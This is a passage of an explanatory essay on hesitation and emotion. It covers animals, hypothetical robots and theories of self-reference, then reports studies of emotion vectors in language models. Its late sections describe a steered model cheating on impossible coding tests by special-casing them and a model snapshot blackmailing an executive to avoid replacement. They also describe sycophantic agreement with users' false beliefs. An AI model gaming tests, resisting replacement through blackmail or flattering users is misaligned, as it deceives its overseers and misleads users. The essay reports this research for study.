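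Later experiments connect looking back and forth with difficult choices. According to Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay between hippocampal sharp wave ripple events and vicarious trial and error*, rats do this when they are very uncertain. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that healthy rats did it more before they had learned where the reward was than afterwards, and that damage to the hippocampus made choices less accurate. Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019), in *Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex alters hippocampal sequences during deliberative decision making*, reduced the behaviour by disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex. In *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error*, rats that looked back and forth were far more likely to then choose correctly, although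 attentiveness might explain both.

The sweeps and the hesitation appear to be distinct. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that constantly alternated between two upcoming paths, about eight times a second. If a rat's brain represents both options even while it runs, the alternation can't be what makes it stop. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* also notes that looking back and forth may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

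Most of these rats were choosing between rewards, but a similar process may occur when one option is frightening. The title of a 2025 paper by Olivia Calvin and colleagues, listed by the Redish Lab, states that the rat hippocampus represents both places to avoid and places to approach during approach-avoidance conflict. Miller's rat may therefore be considering both the food and the shock while it hesitates.

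### Freezing before acting

In 2007 a man with a knife attacked a Dutch police officer in her office in Amsterdam. She froze briefly, then shot him dead. Roelofs (2017) uses the case in *Freeze for action* to introduce freezing, a pause that begins as a defensive reaction. A freezing animal stops moving and its heart slows, but its muscles are tense. It also startles more easily than usual, whereas an animal "playing dead" after a predator has seized it is unresponsive.

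Roelofs compares freezing to a brake on a running engine. A threat prepares the body for fight or flight, but part of the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that became active as the pursuer closed in during Mobbs's maze game, holds back movement. Because the body is already prepared, the animal can act as soon as the brake is released. When researchers block that part of the region in rats, a threat still raises their blood pressure and muscle tone, but they don't become still and their hearts don't slow.

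If freezing prepares an action, it should be stronger when the person can act. Gladwin and colleagues tested this with a game in which an opponent drew either a gun or a phone. Participants had to shoot as fast as possible if it was a gun and hold their fire if it was a phone, and one of the two opponents came with a threat of electric shock. In some rounds, participants had no weapon and could do nothing to prevent the shock. Their hearts slowed more and their bodies swayed less when they were armed, and their hearts slowed further as the moment to respond approached. In a follow-up study, people with more activity in the periaqueductal gray while they froze responded faster afterwards.

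Freezing also changes what people see. Lojowska and colleagues asked people under threat of shock to judge which way a striped pattern was tilted. They became better at judging coarse patterns and worse at fine ones, and those whose hearts slowed more improved more. A walker who freezes may get better at noticing the long shape of a moving snake, but worse at seeing the markings that identify its species.

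The idea that freezing prepares the body for action has some problems. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* notes that in most human studies, participants froze while sitting or standing and looking at unpleasant pictures, even though they had been given no action to prepare for. They may have been preparing to act without being told to, but the studies couldn't detect that. Freezing can also interfere with action. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* describes animals that never learn to escape a shock because they keep freezing at the signal for it.

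Not all freezing is hesitation, either. A fawn that lies still in the grass until a wolf has passed isn't undecided, because lying still is its response to the wolf. The police officer's pause is a better example of hesitation, since she still had to decide what to do.

### When hesitation resembles emotion

An emotion changes several things in an agent together, so a pause, whatever its length, should meet three conditions to count as emotion-like. It should depend on what the agent stands to gain or lose as well as on how uncertain the agent is. It should come with a change in what the agent attends to and is ready to do. And some of the caution should persist when the agent turns to a different task.

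There is evidence that human hesitation meets the first two conditions. Bach's players grew more cautious as they had more tokens to lose, and freezing changes both vision and readiness to act. None of these experiments tested whether the caution carried over to something else. In the closest experiment, with the wheel of fortune and the slot machines, mood carried over, but nobody measured hesitation.

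A calculator that takes 3 seconds to multiply two long numbers fails every part of the test. It takes just as long whether the answer is a drug dose or homework, takes in no new information while it works, and does the next calculation at its usual speed. The delay isn't even hesitation, because the calculator has no conflict or uncertainty to resolve.

An engineer could make the case harder by adding a "critical" button to the calculator. When a nurse presses it, the calculator checks its answer three times, shuts down its other functions, prepares a warning in case the answers disagree, and checks every sum twice for the next hour. It now seems to meet every condition of the test, but a wrong dose matters only to the patient and the nurse, and makes nothing better or worse for the calculator. So the test should require that something matters to the agent itself, as the definition of emotion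 does. It is harder to say what could matter to a machine, and the answer will affect how to interpret a pause by an AI system.

A frightened diver is about to dive from a ten-metre platform. She has done the same dive many times from lower down without hesitating, so she has plenty of evidence about how to do it, but she could hurt herself more badly from this height. She walks easily along the platform at first and slows down near the edge, much as Miller's theory would predict. At the edge, she stares at the water, stops hearing her coach and tenses her legs. She meets the whole test if she climbs down and then hesitates on the three-metre board, which doesn't normally trouble her.

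A calm bomb-disposal expert is harder to classify. She stops before cutting a wire because a mistake would kill her, she attends to nothing else, and her hand is ready. If she then moves straight on to her paperwork at her normal pace, her pause looks more like a raised threshold for acting than like the diver's fear. This isn't conclusive, because a real fright can also pass in seconds. Caution that carries over to the next task is better evidence of fear, provided the person isn't just tired. Fatigue would also slow the diver on the three-metre board, but it would slow her just as much after an hour of easy dives.

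## What self-reference adds to hesitation

The frightened diver knows that she is the one who could be hurt, whereas the calculator with the "critical" button has no representation of itself as something that could be hurt. This makes it tempting to think that a machine with enough self-reference could hesitate the way she does. But self-reference can mean several things. In the weakest sense, an agent refers to itself whenever it uses information about its own state, as a phone does when it dims its screen to save the battery. Four degrees matter for hesitation:

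- a stored variable about the agent's own state, such as its battery level
- monitoring of its own confidence, so that it treats a guess differently from a reliable estimate
- a model of itself as something that can come to harm or regret a choice
- evaluation of its own evaluations, as when someone decides that her fear is excessive

### Four robots at a plank

Suppose that four delivery robots each come to a plank across a stream. Crossing is worth 10 points if the plank holds and −50 if it breaks. A detour over a stone bridge is safe but slow, and is worth 4. Each robot's camera gives the plank a 92% chance of holding, so crossing is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2 points on average. A second look would show that the true chance is either 97%, which makes crossing worth 8.2, or 87%, which makes it worth 2.2. Before the look, both are equally likely. (All the numbers are invented.)

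The battery robot stores its charge level and checks that it has enough for either route. It then compares 5.2 with 4 and crosses. It has used information about itself, but that information gives it no reason to wait.

The confidence robot also tracks how large its camera's errors tend to be. It would cross if a second look gave 97% and take the detour if it gave 87%. The two results are equally likely, so acting after a second look is worth ½ × 8.2 + ½ × 4 = 6.1 points on average. This is 0.9 points more than acting without one, so the robot stops to look again if the delay would lose it fewer points than that.

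The regret robot also simulates itself lying in the stream when it could have taken the stone bridge. It counts half the difference between those outcomes as regret (½ × 54 = 27 points), so it values a fall at −77. Crossing is now worth only about 3 points, and the robot leans towards the detour. But if a second look showed 97%, crossing would be worth 7.4, so looking again would gain the robot about 1.7 points.

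The reviewing robot starts with the regret robot's figures and checks them against its records. Since a fall last month, its regret calculations have made it late many times without preventing any accidents. It removes regret from the sum, which leaves it with the confidence robot's figures.

| Robot | Value of a second look | If a look costs 0.5 | If a look costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Not calculated | Crosses at once | Crosses at once |
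| Confidence | 0.9 | Stops to look | Crosses at once |
| Regret | 1.7 | Stops to look | Stops to look |
| Reviewing | 0.9 after the review | Reviews its figures, then looks | Reviews its figures, then crosses |

More self-reference doesn't always produce more hesitation about the plank. The reviewing robot is less cautious than the regret robot, though it spends some time examining its own caution.

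An engineer could also copy the regret robot's behaviour without a self-model by taking the confidence robot and setting the value of a fall to −77. The two robots would then do the same thing at every plank. But on an icy slope for which she had set no value, only the regret robot could work out what sliding down would do to its wheels and its later deliveries. A self-model is most useful for working out the stakes in situations that nobody has prepared the agent for.

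### Pausing without a self-model

A machine can hesitate without a self-model or any monitoring of its confidence. For example, a drift-diffusion machine could double its threshold when the values of its options are within two points of each other. With evidence as weak as the walker's at dusk, it would take nearly four times as long to decide when the values are close. The subthalamic brake seems to work similarly.

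The machine uses information about itself only in the weakest sense, in that the values it compares are its own. A machine with a fixed threshold doesn't make even this comparison, yet it still slows down at dusk without needing to detect that it is uncertain.

Self-reference isn't enough for emotion-like hesitation either. A museum guide program could have all four degrees of self-reference. It could track its memory use, estimate its confidence, predict which of its choices it will later rate as mistakes, and check whether those ratings are too harsh. If its only task is to choose between two equally good greetings, it may pause for a long time, but the pause doesn't depend on what the program could lose, because it can't lose anything.

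Self-description may even have no effect on behaviour. Borotschnig describes a robot controller that displays "fear=0.8" to an engineer, but nothing in the controller reads the display, so the robot would behave the same if she unplugged the screen.

The regret robot nominally has something to lose. Its self-model represents a broken robot in the stream, but its designer supplied the −50 that makes this outcome bad. A self-model can represent who would be harmed, but it can't by itself make the harm matter. Evolution may have given the diver her aversion to injury in much the same way. If so, the remaining difference between them may be that her injury would harm her even if she had no aversion to it, rather than that she has more self-reference. It's unclear whether a fall would be bad for the robot apart from the −50.

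### A dolphin near its threshold

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues tested whether an animal could monitor its own uncertainty. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial and get an easy one. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was so close to 2,100 hertz that it could barely hear the difference. People given a similar task used the option in almost the same way.

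The dolphin also swam quickly to a paddle when the tone was easy to classify, but slowed down and wavered between the paddles when the tone was near the dolphin's threshold. This hesitation looks much like the confidence robot stopping at the plank.

But the dolphin could have learned to skip without monitoring anything. It found out after each choice whether it had been right, so it could have stored a value for each paddle at each tone. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and skipping is worth 0.7, because the reward comes later. For a very low tone, the "low" paddle is correct nearly every time, so its value is close to 1. Near the threshold, each of the main paddles is correct about half the time, so both are worth about 0.5 and skipping is the best choice. Skipping would then be a learned response to a range of tones, much as the walker's avoidance of the bend is a learned response to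 a place.

Smith and others replied with an experiment on macaques in 2006. The animals received feedback only after every four trials, with all the rewards first and then all the penalties, so they couldn't tell which choice had earned which result. One macaque still skipped mainly the trials it found hardest, which is difficult to explain by the rewards attached to particular stimuli. But the animal could have been responding to how close a stimulus was to the boundary between two categories, without representing itself as unsure.

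The dolphin's wavering doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because a drift-diffusion process also slows near a threshold. The 1995 experiment varied the tone but not what the dolphin stood to lose, so it gives no evidence that the wavering was emotion-like.

### Losing control of attention

Sloman makes the strongest case that some emotions need self-reference. He divides the mind into three layers. A reactive layer responds to conditions as they arise, a deliberative layer works out what could happen next, and a self-monitoring layer, which he calls "meta-management", observes and directs the agent's own thinking. Different emotions involve different layers. The walker's startled jump needs only the reactive layer, while dread of a medical result also needs the deliberative layer, because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

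Grief, infatuation and humiliation can involve losing control of one's own attention. A humiliated man trying to read a report keeps replaying the dinner where everyone laughed at him, even though he keeps turning his attention back to the report. Sloman argues that only an agent that can control its attention can lose control of it, so these emotions require the self-monitoring layer.

The reviewing robot could end up in this state. Suppose it removes regret from its sum, but its simulation of the fall keeps running and adding the 27 points back. Each time, the robot notices, removes them and starts again. It now stays at the plank because it can't carry out its own decision to stop considering the fall. The battery robot couldn't hesitate for this reason, since it doesn't decide what to consider. This kind of hesitation also helps distinguish the diver from the bomb-disposal expert. If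 the diver tells herself to stop staring at the water and can't, she has lost control of her attention, while the expert keeps hers on the wire deliberately.

Sloman thinks these states, too, are side effects of useful mechanisms. Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka hope to use this idea to unify worry, rumination, obsessive thoughts and insomnia, among other things. On this view, adding self-monitoring to a robot helps it correct itself but also gives it a new way to get stuck.

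Sloman's argument may prove slightly less than he wants. An agent can't lose control of its attention unless something controls it, but that something need not monitor the agent's thinking. If a faulty sensor keeps sending alarms that get past the filter Sloman proposed with Beaudoin, the delivery robot will repeatedly drop its task, even though it has no representation of its own attention. Sloman could answer that this is mere distraction, because the robot never tries to get its attention back. That distinction seems to fit the humiliated man, whose repeated efforts to regain his attention are part of his trouble, but it implies that the self-monitoring layer is necessary for the struggle against intrusions, not for the intrusions themselves.

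### Whether fear needs a self

Self-reference might also be what makes an emotion felt. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, summarize their view as "no self, no emotion". They describe what happens when a person sees a snake at her feet roughly as follows:

1. Her visual cortex represents the snake.
2. Her brain combines this with what she knows about snakes, without her being conscious of it yet.
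3. A further representation of that combination makes her aware that there is something dangerous nearby.
4. If the combination also includes her knowledge of herself, she is aware that *she* is in danger, and she can feel afraid.

LeDoux and Brown don't think that self-awareness is enough to produce an emotion. A person can be aware that she is the one looking at a pencil without feeling anything about it. When she sees a snake, the circuits that control defensive responses also arouse her brain and body, and she recognises the situation as one of fear.

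Their evidence includes people with amygdala damage, who have weaker bodily responses to threats but can still feel fear. It also includes healthy people who report no fear when their amygdala responds to a threat they don't consciously see. This supports LeDoux's separation of the defensive response from the feeling. But it doesn't show that the healthy people felt no fear because they lacked a representation of the self, since they were also unaware of the threat.

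The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held the opposite view. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), he argued that all mammals have emotional feelings, which depend on old regions beneath the cortex. Electrically stimulating these regions produces seven kinds of emotional arousal, including fear, rage and play. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* adds that animals will work vigorously to turn on the stimulation that sustains some of these states, and that they can feel a state as pleasant or unpleasant without being able to reflect on it.

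LeDoux and Brown reply that people give only vague reports when surgeons stimulate their amygdala. The stimulation might cause a general, distressing arousal that patients then interpret as fear. Working for stimulation is also weaker evidence of feeling than it seems, because a simple reinforcement-learning program will also work to obtain a reward signal. Panksepp's supporters can point out that a rat, unlike the program, shares brain anatomy with people who tell us that they feel things. The dispute is mainly about how much that similarity matters. LeDoux and Brown give it little weight because they doubt that these circuits produce feelings even in humans.

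A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* suggests that emotions are impulses to approach or avoid objects, and that these impulses need some implicit sense of self, but not the abstract self-representation that LeDoux and Brown require. A rat has to distinguish itself from a shock to back away from it, but it doesn't need memories of its life.

For Panksepp, Miller's rat, wavering between food and shock, is probably afraid. LeDoux and Brown allow that an animal might be conscious of danger, but they wouldn't call its state an emotion unless it could represent itself as the one in danger. They also hold that nobody can be mistaken about which emotion she is feeling. On their view, a diver who sincerely says that she is only checking the wind is not afraid, even if her legs are shaking and she can't let go of the rail. *Exploring quantitative measures in metacognition of emotion* presents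 its results as support for the same theory, but its suggestion that people with mood disorders may not identify their own emotions precisely is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The reviewing robot represents the danger, itself as the one who would fall, and its own evaluation of the fall. If felt emotion consisted only of representations about representations, it would be hard to say what the robot lacked. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a discussion of LeDoux's later book of that name, similarly asks why re-representing mental contents should be more than another kind of cognition. LeDoux and Brown can reply that their theory is about particular brain networks and inputs from a living body. But then self-reference is only one part of the explanation, and the robot can't acquire the other parts by modelling itself in more detail.

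### States that refer to themselves

In all these views the self is the agent. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, describe a different kind of self-reference, in which an experience refers to itself. They argue that an unpleasant experience is unpleasant because it contains the command "less of me", and a pleasant one is pleasant because it contains the command "more of me". "Me" here means the experience, not the person, so on the face of it the command doesn't require a concept of oneself.

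Barlassina and Hayward reach this theory by rejecting two simpler ones. According to the first, a burnt hand feels bad because the pain commands the person to deal with the injury. But mild hunger doesn't feel bad, even though it commands her to eat, and misery can feel terrible without commanding her to do anything in particular about the world. According to the second, a sensation is unpleasant when a separate mental state commands less of it. They object that a smoker can have an urge for the feeling of smoke in her throat, get that feeling and not enjoy it.

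The second theory also has trouble explaining the case of a 57-year-old man who had lost sensation in his left hand after a stroke. When researchers applied laser pulses to that hand, he felt no pain even at three times the energy that hurt his right hand. But at somewhat lower energies he already reported something "clearly unpleasant" that he wanted to avoid, and he couldn't say where it was or what it was like. Barlassina and Hayward conclude that he had the command but no sensation that a separate state could be about.

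This theory suggests why unpleasant feelings and hesitation go together. The command doesn't specify how to obey it, so a creature with an injured ankle can change its gait, rest or, if it is human, take a painkiller. Barlassina and Hayward think such commands evolved because of this flexibility, since simple animals could manage with fixed responses, while more complex ones had to learn what would help. The diver's dread is likewise a command for less of itself that doesn't specify how, so she stands still while she works out whether to climb down, dive and get it over with, or shut her eyes.

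Such commands have a drawback. Shutting her eyes may reduce the dread without making the dive any safer. A defender of the first theory could add that her dread is about the water and only seems to be about itself because getting away from the water also ends the dread.

A program's penalty signal isn't a feeling just because the program acts to reduce it, even though such a program might seem to contain a "less of me" command. Barlassina and Hayward restrict their theory to creatures of some cognitive complexity, and they are explaining what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, not what makes a state an experience.

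### An emotional controller without self-knowledge

Borotschnig approaches the matter from the other side and asks how much of emotion an engineer can build while leaving out the features that major theories connect with consciousness. In the version of his paper that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026, he sets four restrictions on the controller that combines needs with emotional "hunches" from memory:

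- It has no shared workspace that makes any internal content available to many different parts of the system.
- It has no representations about having internal states.
- It doesn't combine past episodes into a life story.
- Each part learns only from its own errors, so that training can't tie the parts together.

Borotschnig's toy example is an agent moving through a crowd, with one need for company and another for independence. Only the agent's controller can read its memory, so the memory does not become a shared workspace. He argues that this agent satisfies all four restrictions and still has emotion-like control.

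The agent has self-reference in the weakest sense, because it has to track its own needs, but it isn't allowed to represent *that* it has them. This restriction becomes hard to apply when Borotschnig lets the memory include an estimate of how reliable its hunch is, based on how closely the present situation resembles a past one. The estimate could be a fact about the two situations or a measure of the agent's own confidence, which is the same ambiguity as in the dolphin's case. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* observes that it becomes a challenge to say exactly what a representation of a representation is as soon as someone tries to build one into an AI system.

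Borotschnig doesn't discuss hesitation, but his equations show how the agent would behave when its needs conflict. Suppose that its score for approaching the crowd is 1 and its score for avoiding it is 0.8. The controller turns these scores into weights:

weight of approach = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 0.8)/τ))

Here τ sets how evenly the controller spreads its weight, and Borotschnig suggests that high arousal should lower τ to make the controller more decisive. If τ is 1, approach gets a weight of 55%, and an agent that picks its actions at random according to such weights will keep changing direction. If τ is 0.1, the weight is 88% and the agent mostly goes forward. This agent wavers when calm and commits when agitated, which is the reverse of the diver. An engineer could make it more like her by adding a "stop and watch" policy that gains weight when a threat and a need conflict, and the four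 restrictions would allow this.

The design can also make caution carry over from one task to the next. Borotschnig adds a "mood" that keeps between 90% and 99% of its previous value at each step and takes the rest from the current emotion. After a fright, the mood would take between about 7 and 69 steps to lose half its strength. With both additions, the agent's pauses could depend on its needs, change what it was ready to do and leave it more cautious afterwards, without the agent representing itself as afraid or undecided. Adding a self-model wouldn't answer the open question of whether the agent's needs are really its own.

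An agent without self-knowledge may still have feelings, depending on who is right in the earlier dispute. If LeDoux and Brown are right, the agent can't feel fear, and by their definition it has no emotion. If Panksepp is right that feeling doesn't require reflection, banning self-representation removes little of the risk that the agent feels. Borotschnig says his restrictions can't certify that an agent lacks consciousness, and that they target consciousness in the sense of information being widely available for use, not raw experience.

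Guilt, shame and pride are harder for him because they seem to require a self. He considers a dog that looks guilty after its owner gives angry signals. The dog may have learned that these signals are unpleasant and that a certain posture restores good relations, and his controller could perhaps learn the same. A person who feels guilty about something nobody else knows she did is different, because she has no angry signals to respond to.

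Borotschnig's proof also relies on a simple agent whose designer has fixed every part by hand. A trained neural network might develop representations of its own state because they help it perform well, even if its designers never planned for them. He suggests looking for these by training a separate program to recover information about the agent's state or identity from the network's internal activity. If this worked, it would show that the information was present. To find out whether the network used it, a researcher would have to change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changed too.

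## Emotion representations in language models

Researchers study emotion in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by reading a network's activity and then changing it. The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found patterns of activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. When they strengthened or weakened some of these patterns, the model's choices and behavior changed.

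### From stories to vectors

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which adjust the numbers using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

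In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that representing emotions helps with this prediction, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant.

An emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted theirs as follows:

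1. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with instructions to convey the emotion without naming it.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
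4. They removed patterns that were also prominent when the model processed emotionally neutral text.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (3, 7) for stories about fear and (1, 7) for all the stories. The vector for "afraid" would be the difference, (2, 0). The 7 cancels because every story produces it, whatever the emotion.

Researchers can then measure how strongly the model's activity on a new text points along the vector. One test used messages in which a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol, and varied only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell, so the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

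Steering tests whether the model uses this information, by adding the vector to the activity while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + s × (typical size of the activity) × (vector scaled to length 1)

At a strength s of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as large as the model's usual activity. A negative s suppresses the emotion concept. If the model's behaviour then changes, the vector affects that behaviour.

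### Valence, arousal and preference

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the 171 vectors differ mainly along two axes, much like those in human psychology. The first ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second from serene states to agitated ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first axis correlated with the ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with the ratings of arousal at 0.66.

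This didn't surprise the researchers much, since they expected that a simple analysis of the emotion words themselves might give a similar map. The map is a good check that the vectors match their labels, but it would look the same in a model that only described emotions well.

In the experiment on preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71), and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

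They then steered the model as it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its matchups against an activity that previously had the same score, and one that lost 303 would win about 15%. Across 35 vectors, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most when added.

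The vectors therefore affect choice, but it is less clear that they work as evaluations of the options. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" might change what the option means to the model, as writing "blissfully" in front of them would, instead of making the model value the same option more highly. The steering was also strong, with the added vector half the typical size of the model's activity.

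### Cheating on impossible tasks

To study conduct, Sofroniew and colleagues used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The model can report the problem or cheat, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. They steered it with strengths from −0.1 to +0.1 and counted how often it cheated:

| Vector | Suppressed (−0.1) | Strengthened (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|
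| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

Strengthening a vector had the opposite effect from suppressing it, and the two vectors worked in opposite directions. This suggests that steering did not simply disrupt the model, since disruption should have had similar effects whether a vector was strengthened or suppressed.

One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard method allows. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sum almost instantly. The model used this trick in 30% of runs without steering, in all runs with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none with it at −0.05. In one steered run, its code checked only that the first ten numbers were evenly spaced before applying the formula, so it would have returned a wrong total for a list whose later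 numbers broke the pattern.

The text of that run contained no clear sign of desperation, and its reasoning was methodical. Suppressing "calm" had more obvious effects on the text, including outbursts in capital letters and the model openly asking whether it was supposed to cheat. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore proposes monitoring the vectors directly. It also warns that training a model not to express an emotion might only teach it to conceal the state.

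The "desperate" vector was also active without steering. In one run, its activation rose as the model's attempts failed, then fell once the trick passed the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that many other representations contribute to behaviour this complex.

Strengthening "calm" had a drawback. Like strengthening "happy" or "loving", it made the model more likely to go along with users' implausible beliefs. Suppressing these representations made the model harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but strengthening "loving" made it encourage the belief.

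### Suppressing "nervous"

Another test put the model in a fictional company where it was going to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to recognise the situation as a test. The results therefore apply to that snapshot, and Anthropic says the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

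The snapshot used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with "desperate" at +0.05, and none with "calm" at +0.05. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so valence alone doesn't explain these effects. Moderate anger raised the rate, but stronger anger lowered it, apparently by disrupting the model's planning.

Suppressing "nervous" also raised the blackmail rate. The model reasoned confidently and mostly stopped expressing the moral reservations that otherwise appeared even in runs that ended in blackmail. Anthropic's summary describes the effect as though removing the model's hesitation had emboldened it. This would fit Gray and McNaughton's theory, in which anxiety increases the weight given to possible bad outcomes and anti-anxiety drugs make rats bolder.

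But the experiment measured how often the model blackmailed someone, not whether it hesitated first. The vector may have changed the kind of character the model was writing, since confident schemers in fiction also tend to have few scruples. Strengthening "calm" and suppressing "nervous" changed the blackmail rate in opposite directions, so "calm" is not just the opposite of "nervous", and less agitation alone does not explain the effect.

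### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words it is processing or about to produce. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector is active for the child and may subside when the story ends. The study found nothing in the model that clearly worked like a lasting human mood. A person who receives terrible news, for example, usually stays sad while reading something cheerful.

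The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state in the model. They trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activity, using dialogues in which the character might hide the emotion or talk about something else. The classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form the method can't detect.

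The model has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and a separate set for the other party's. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the model used nearly the same two sets when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters.

Post-training made the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active just before a reply, and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors less active. The pattern was otherwise similar to the pretrained model's, which suggests that the model acquired most of it from human writing.

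### Results in open models

Because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activity, other researchers have looked for emotion vectors in models whose internal numbers are public. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, June 2026) reports on two small ones, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models using both sets of stories.

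The valence axis reappeared, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, but these are the best values from dozens of layers. In Gemma the correlation peaked early and then fell sharply, while in Apertus it was near zero until more than halfway through the layers. Arousal replicated poorly. Its correlation never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories but reached 0.45 with Gemma's, so the result depends partly on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test whether the vectors affect behaviour.

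In September, Hollowell (2026) followed the original method more closely in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and fed them to Gemma-2-27B, a model that had only been pretrained. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72 and arousal at 0.67. The arousal result held only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions included, so he doesn't count it as replicated.

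Hollowell also examined the numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before any layer processes it. These don't depend on context, but they already contained much of the map, including a correlation of 0.48 for valence. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 at that stage and rose through the layers. So a good part of the valence axis comes from the associations of individual words, in a model that nobody had trained to play an assistant. He also found that at least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to tokens with no conceptual content, which is a reason not to read too much into where a vector peaks. He did not run any steering experiments.

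A less successful replication shows how much the extraction method matters. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tested 20 emotions in several families of small models. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions in any of them. But Jeong subtracted the activity for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average for all emotions.

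Suppose happy stories give the vector (5, 2), sad stories (5, −2) and neutral text (0, 0), where the 5 reflects whatever emotional stories have in common. Subtracting the neutral text leaves the happy and sad vectors unchanged, so they still share the 5 and point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions). Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (5, 0), instead gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions. The choice of baseline may therefore explain Jeong's negative result.

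Jeong's vectors could still steer the models' tone. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. In some models, however, stronger steering made the text repetitive or incoherent, and in the Qwen models it produced stray Chinese words with related emotional meanings. A vector can evidently change a model's tone even when the arrangement of the model's emotion vectors looks nothing like how emotions are arranged in human psychology.

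### Bad news in the early layers

Valence is usually treated as a single scale from bad to good. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether language models process negative and positive valence in the same place. The experiments used three small models (Llama-3.2-1B and two versions of Qwen2.5) and 100 sets of three sentences. In one set, the writer is accepted into a PhD programme in one sentence, is rejected from it in another, and only receives an email about it in the third.

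Venkatesh ran a model on the good or bad news and saved its activity at one layer. He then ran it on the neutral sentence, replaced that layer's activity with the saved activity, and measured how much this shifted the likely next words between congratulations and a flatter response. He repeated this for every layer. The effect of good news peaked between 53% and 66% of the way through the models, and the effect of bad news peaked between 14% and 27%.

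The shared neutral sentence controls for topic. A model that reacted only to the mention of a PhD would respond similarly to acceptance and rejection. But in 69% to 85% of the sets, depending on the model, good and bad news moved the score in opposite directions. This control doesn't rule out a reaction to single words. Venkatesh notes the resemblance to animals that process threats faster than rewards, but offers the simpler explanation that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect with little context.

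The measure also has problems. Five of the six words in the main "negative" list, such as "okay" and "noted", are neutral. Two alternative lists gave the same overall direction, though they ranked the sentences somewhat differently. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score. Bad news should lower the score, so if the calculation kept the sign of the change, the "peak" for bad news would be the layer where the news lowered it least.

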